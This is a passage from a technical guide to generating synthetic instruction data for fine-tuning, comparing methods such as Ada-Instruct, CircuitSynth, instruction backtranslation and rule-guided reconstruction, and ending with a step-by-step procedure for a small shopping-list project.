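| CommonsenseQA | 59.0% | 71.4% | 64.0% | 75.5% |

The comparison between Ada-Instruct and Self-Instruct is informative because both used the same ten examples and produced the same amount of data. The Evol-Instruct figures come from models that other researchers had already released. The programming model had 78,000 training examples. The model tested on common sense had 250,000, but it was a general assistant, not trained specifically for that test. On HumanEval, Ada-Instruct leads Evol-Instruct by two problems out of 164.

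Length explains only a little of the advantage over Self-Instruct. The model scored 61.0% on HumanEval when trained on 5,000 instructions of all lengths, and 57.9% when trained on 5,000 instructions shorter than 90 tokens, which is still far above Self-Instruct's 47.0%. The fine-tuned generator must have matched the target in other ways too. Cui and Wang support this with two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, but those are weak evidence, and the benchmark scores are stronger.

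Fine-tuning also doesn't seem to have made the instructions repetitive. Pairs of generated programming problems were less similar than pairs from Self-Instruct. But the ten examples define the target, so if all ten are about lists of numbers, the generator may write only problems of that kind. Also, only 46.9% of the generated examples for one programming benchmark had code that passed its tests, although training on only the passing examples gave about the same results as training on all of them.

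Mixing source models is another way to change the generator, but the experiment described in the previous sections mixed only the responses.

### Planning what to ask about

Verbalized Sampling and a memory of earlier output both help keep a generator from repeating itself, but the generator still determines the topics. Other methods plan the topics in advance. TCIA does this by searching over constraints, and KITE does it by targeting weak skills.

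The simplest method is to generate instructions from a grid of attributes. For the shopping-list product, a developer might list six kinds of request (such as leaving out what is already in the kitchen), five diets and four output formats. That makes 120 combinations, and 20 instructions for each would give 2,400. Every combination is certain to be present, even those the generator would be unlikely to produce on its own.

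The guarantee covers only what is in the grid. All 20 instructions for one combination could be nearly identical, and if nobody listed allergies, the dataset may never mention them. Some combinations are also unnatural, such as a vegan recipe for roast lamb, and generating instructions for them adds artificial requirements.

A simple alternative is to put a different persona in each prompt, as Zhu and colleagues did with GPT-4o in the BARE experiments. On maths problems, this reduced average similarity from 0.427 to 0.308, about as low as with a base model. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose only from about 22% to 24%, apparently because the personas changed the story around each problem and not the mathematics. Personas raised accuracy more on questions about Wikipedia articles (from 40% to 52%) but lowered it on medical questions (from 71% to 62%). They didn't make generated emails more varied.

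#### Trees and circuits

A model can also draw up the plan. In *CircuitSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe TreeSynth, a 2025 method that divides the space of possible examples into branches, divides those again, and generates examples for every leaf. They object that its branches are mutually exclusive, while real categories overlap. For example, a vegetarian meal can also be cheap. A tree could handle this by splitting each diet by price, but each added attribute multiplies the number of leaves.

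Their own method separates the plan from the writing.

1. A large Llama model writes 100,000 examples, each with a plan that lists its attributes. A program discards plans that break the rules of the task.
2. A probabilistic circuit learns how often attributes occur together. This is a network of sums and products that can compute the exact probability of any combination. The developer builds the rules into its structure, so a forbidden combination has a probability of zero.
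3. An optimiser adjusts the probabilities to meet minimum shares that the developer has set for rare attributes.
4. The circuit draws a plan, and a smaller Llama model turns it into text. A further program blocks any token that would contradict the plan.

The third step looks for the smallest change that meets the target. If $P(z)$ is the original probability of plan *z*, and $g(z)$ is 1 if the plan contains a rare attribute and 0 if not, the new distribution $P'$ minimises

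$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_z P'(z)\,g(z)\ge b.$$

Suppose 2% of plans mention an allergy and the developer wants at least 10%. With a single target like this, the solution multiplies the probability of every plan that mentions an allergy by 5 and that of every other plan by about 0.92. Among the plans that mention an allergy, the mix of diets and formats stays the same as in the large model's output.

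Cheng and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of database records and on logic puzzles. The table gives results for one set of database records. "Valid" is the share of outputs that obeyed the rules. The last column gives the bits per token that a model trained on the data needed to encode text, so lower is better.

| Method | Valid | Coverage of rare combinations | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
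| Llama 8B without a plan | 76.4% | 15.2% | 2.65 |
| Evol-Instruct | 82.5% | 19.4% | 2.71 |
| TreeSynth | 96.8% | 35.2% | 2.29 |
| Circuit with rules, not trained on the large model's plans | 100% | 10.5% | 2.98 |
| Circuit trained on the plans, without rules | 88.4% | 38.2% | 2.15 |
| CircuitSynth | 100% | 52.1% | 2.08 |

The two partial versions show unusually clearly that validity and variety are separate. Rules alone made every output valid but gave the worst coverage in the table. Learning from the large model's plans more than doubled Llama's coverage without a plan, but 11.6% of the outputs still broke the rules.

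This is encouraging for tasks with a fixed set of fields, such as filling in forms, but it is much weaker evidence about open-ended instructions, where nobody can list every attribute. Bits per token also don't measure whether the trained model would follow instructions better. The TreeSynth results come from a competing method's paper, and some of them conflict. TreeSynth's overall validity on another set of records is 92.4%, but none of the four categories reported for that set exceeds 89.1%.

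### Starting from real documents

Another source of variety is text that people have already written. In instruction backtranslation, a model is given a document and writes an instruction that the document would answer. Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta developed the method in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), using 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses.

1. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the pairs in reverse, so that it learned to predict an instruction from a response.
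2. This model wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from web pages.
3. A second LLaMA model, which they had trained on the same pairs in the normal direction, rated every new pair on a five-point scale.
4. They trained a better model on the human-written pairs and the best new ones, had it rate all the new pairs again, and trained the final model on its selection.

The last selection kept 41,821 pairs, about 8%. The ratings were essential, because training on unselected pairs didn't improve the model, no matter how many there were. Training on only the selected pairs worked no better than training on only human-written ones, but training on both worked clearly better than training on the human-written pairs alone.

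The final 65-billion-parameter model won 83.7% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. A LLaMA model of the same size won 71.8% after training on 9,000 human-written examples from the same collection as the seeds.

The method works against diversity collapse in both instructions and responses, since the passages vary in subject and people wrote the responses. However, there is little direct evidence that the instructions are more varied. Li and colleagues compared the instructions' main verbs and objects and found more variety among the rarer tasks, but the parser could identify such a pair in only 8% of the human-written instructions and 13% of the generated ones.

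The documents also determine which tasks the dataset can contain. The web has many articles and few replies in unusual formats, and the model was poor at requests such as drawing pictures with text characters. For the shopping-list product, recipe pages would mostly produce instructions to write recipes, which are off task. The developer would do better to use the recipes as inputs and look for instructions in customer emails or search logs.

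A more recent example of anchoring is *Nemotron 3 Super*, where NVIDIA filled expert-written financial questions with the names of real companies.

### Repairing weak instructions

Developers usually throw away instructions that a judge scores poorly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reuse them in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*. They had GPT-4o-mini score about 300,000 examples from five public datasets, including Alpaca and WizardLM, and kept 123,786 with low scores. They then grouped similar examples, picked representatives and merged these into 54,888 new examples.

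To merge two examples, GPT-4o-mini first lists their key terms and decides how closely their subjects are related. It then writes three candidates, each using a different merging strategy suited to that relationship. Each candidate is then checked for the key terms, a clear question with enough context, and an answer to that question. Each combination of faults has a fixed repair prompt, and the model gets up to two more attempts. A second round of checks and repairs changes only the answer.

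The researchers trained three models on the result. The table shows the average over five benchmarks for two of them.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All the low-scoring originals | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Low-scoring originals, each rewritten separately | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Representatives merged in one step, without checks | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| The longest low-scoring originals | 42.7 | 57.0 |
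| New instructions from Self-Instruct | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| All 300,932 originals | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Merged examples with checks and repairs | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Merging, checking and repairing in stages scored about six points higher than merging in one step. With Llama, though, choosing the longest low-scoring originals did almost as well as the whole procedure. The figures for the full method average only two training runs, and most of the others come from one. The researchers didn't measure diversity, and they acknowledge that merging may also have changed the mix of subjects.

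Several people also compared 30 of the merged examples with their sources. The question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful to the sources in only 18, and only 14 examples passed all five criteria. The sample is small. Training on partly faulty data still helped, as it did with Self-Instruct.

#### When reconstruction causes drift

In one documented failure, several requests for a short review of a named phone app with a given star rating were merged into a question about how to explore the metaphor of apps as companions on a journey. The response discussed users' emotional connections with their apps, so the example was useless for learning to write app reviews. The merged instruction also asked which other terms "we" could "bridge", apparently echoing a merging strategy called term bridging.

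The paper's example of the procedure seems to have the same problem, although the researchers don't list it as a failure. The sources asked for sentences in a foreign language and for translations from Russian. The result asked how to use terms such as "business processes" and "specialized dictionaries" to create a "cohesive language translation framework". After one repair made the question more specific and another added a missing key term to the answer, the example passed every automatic check.

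Those checks compare the new example with its sources' vocabulary, but they do not test whether the task is still the same. Requiring every key term may even encourage drift, because a general discussion can include them all more easily than a specific request can. A developer who repairs instructions should therefore repeat the on-task check afterwards, using the original description of the target.

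### What filters can't add

A filter can only choose among the instructions it receives. If topic *i* has share $p_i$ of a dataset and the filter keeps a share $k_i$ of its instructions, the topic's new share is

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i k_i}{\sum_j p_j k_j}.$$

If $p_i$ is zero, $p_i'$ is zero too, whatever the filter does.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 instructions for the shopping-list product. 900 are about sorting the list, 60 are about changing the quantities, 40 are about the history of the dish, which is off task, and none are about allergies. Removing near-duplicates might leave 30, 20 and 10 in the first three groups. The dataset is now much less repetitive, but it still has nothing about allergies, and the share of off-task instructions has risen from 4% to 17%. Off-task instructions are often less repetitive than the rest, so removing duplicates can increase their share of the training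 data.

An on-task filter would then remove the ten questions about history, leaving 50 relevant instructions on two topics. The dataset would be smaller but no more varied than before.

Generating more instructions to replace the rejected ones helps only if the generator is likely to write the kind that is missing. If one call in 5,000 produces an instruction that mentions an allergy, the developer can expect to pay for 5,000 calls to get one. Naming allergies in the prompt, or adding a seed instruction about them, would probably produce one on the first call.

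Filters are still worth using for what they can do, as the drift filter in the speech experiment showed.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in cost as well as purpose, and most of the costs are small for a dataset of a few thousand instructions.

| Method | Mainly addresses | Can worsen | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARE | Diversity collapse | Realism and correctness | Two calls per example and access to a base model | Trained models on maths, code and question answering |
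| Ada-Instruct | Task drift | Correctness, and dependence on a few seeds | Fine-tuning a generator for each task | Trained models on code, maths and common sense |
| Personas or a grid | Diversity collapse | Drift through unnatural combinations | Some planning, but no extra calls | Trained models for personas |
| CircuitSynth | Diversity collapse and rule-breaking | Coverage of anything outside the plan | About 16 hours on eight GPUs | Mostly the dataset; a trained model only on text prediction |
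| Backtranslation | Diversity collapse | Drift towards what the documents contain | Writing and rating about 12 pairs for each one kept | Trained models on general requests |
| Rule-guided reconstruction | Poor-quality examples | Task drift | About half a US cent per example, or $274 in total | Trained models on general benchmarks |
| Filters | Near-duplicates or drift | Loss of unusual but useful instructions | A judge, and people to check it | A trained speech model for drift |

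Evol-Instruct costs 0.3 cents per example, according to the reconstruction study, so the price of generation is seldom a good reason to choose a worse method. The time people spend writing seeds and checking the output is likely to be the larger expense.

### A procedure for a small project

The steps below use the shopping-list product as an example and suit a developer who wants about 2,000 instructions for a narrow task. The numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has established the right limits.

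1. Write a page that describes the target task. It should be detailed enough to settle borderline cases.

2. Collect real instructions, perhaps 300 from a trial with users, and divide them before generating anything. Use 50 as seeds, keep 100 for comparison during generation, and put 150 aside for the final test. The generator should never receive the last two groups.

3. Train a baseline on one fixed instruction paired with many different recipes. This shows how far the developer can get without generating any instructions.

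4. Make a grid of attributes from the description and cross out unnatural combinations. For the first hop, put a few human-written seeds and one combination from the grid in each prompt, and ask for several different instructions.

5. After every hop, have people label 200 new instructions as on or off task. Calculate the Vendi score for 100 instructions from the hop, for 100 of its on-task instructions and for the 100 real ones, all with the same embedding model. Also list the combinations that are still missing.

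6. Stop expanding when a hop crosses a limit that was set beforehand. The limits here are an on-task ratio of 90% and a Vendi score among on-task instructions of at least 80% of the real score, which is 32 in this example.

| | Real instructions | Hop 1 | Hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-task ratio | 100% | 95% | 84% |
| Vendi score, all instructions | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Vendi score, on-task instructions only | 40 | 34 | 28 |

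The second hop fails both limits, even though off-task instructions raised its overall Vendi score. With 200 labels, the 84% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the drop below 90% is unlikely to be due to chance.

7. Discard the second hop and return to the human-written seeds. Write new seeds for the missing combinations and generate from those, instead of rewriting the first hop's output again. If the next attempt also crosses a limit, the project needs more real instructions or a clearer description of the task.

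8. Remove near-duplicates and then off-task instructions, and measure the dataset again. Have someone read a sample of what the filters rejected.

9. Train a model on the final dataset, with the same recipes, number of examples and source of responses as the baseline. Train each version several times and compare them on the 150 real instructions. Also test them with unfamiliar constraints, and check for unrequested additions.

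The baseline is easy to beat, since even Evol-Instruct's drifted data did so by a wide margin over a fixed instruction in Zoom's experiment. Training another model on an equal number of examples that use only the 50 human-written seeds would give a more useful comparison. If the generated instructions don't beat the seeds, collecting more real instructions would be a better use of the remaining budget.
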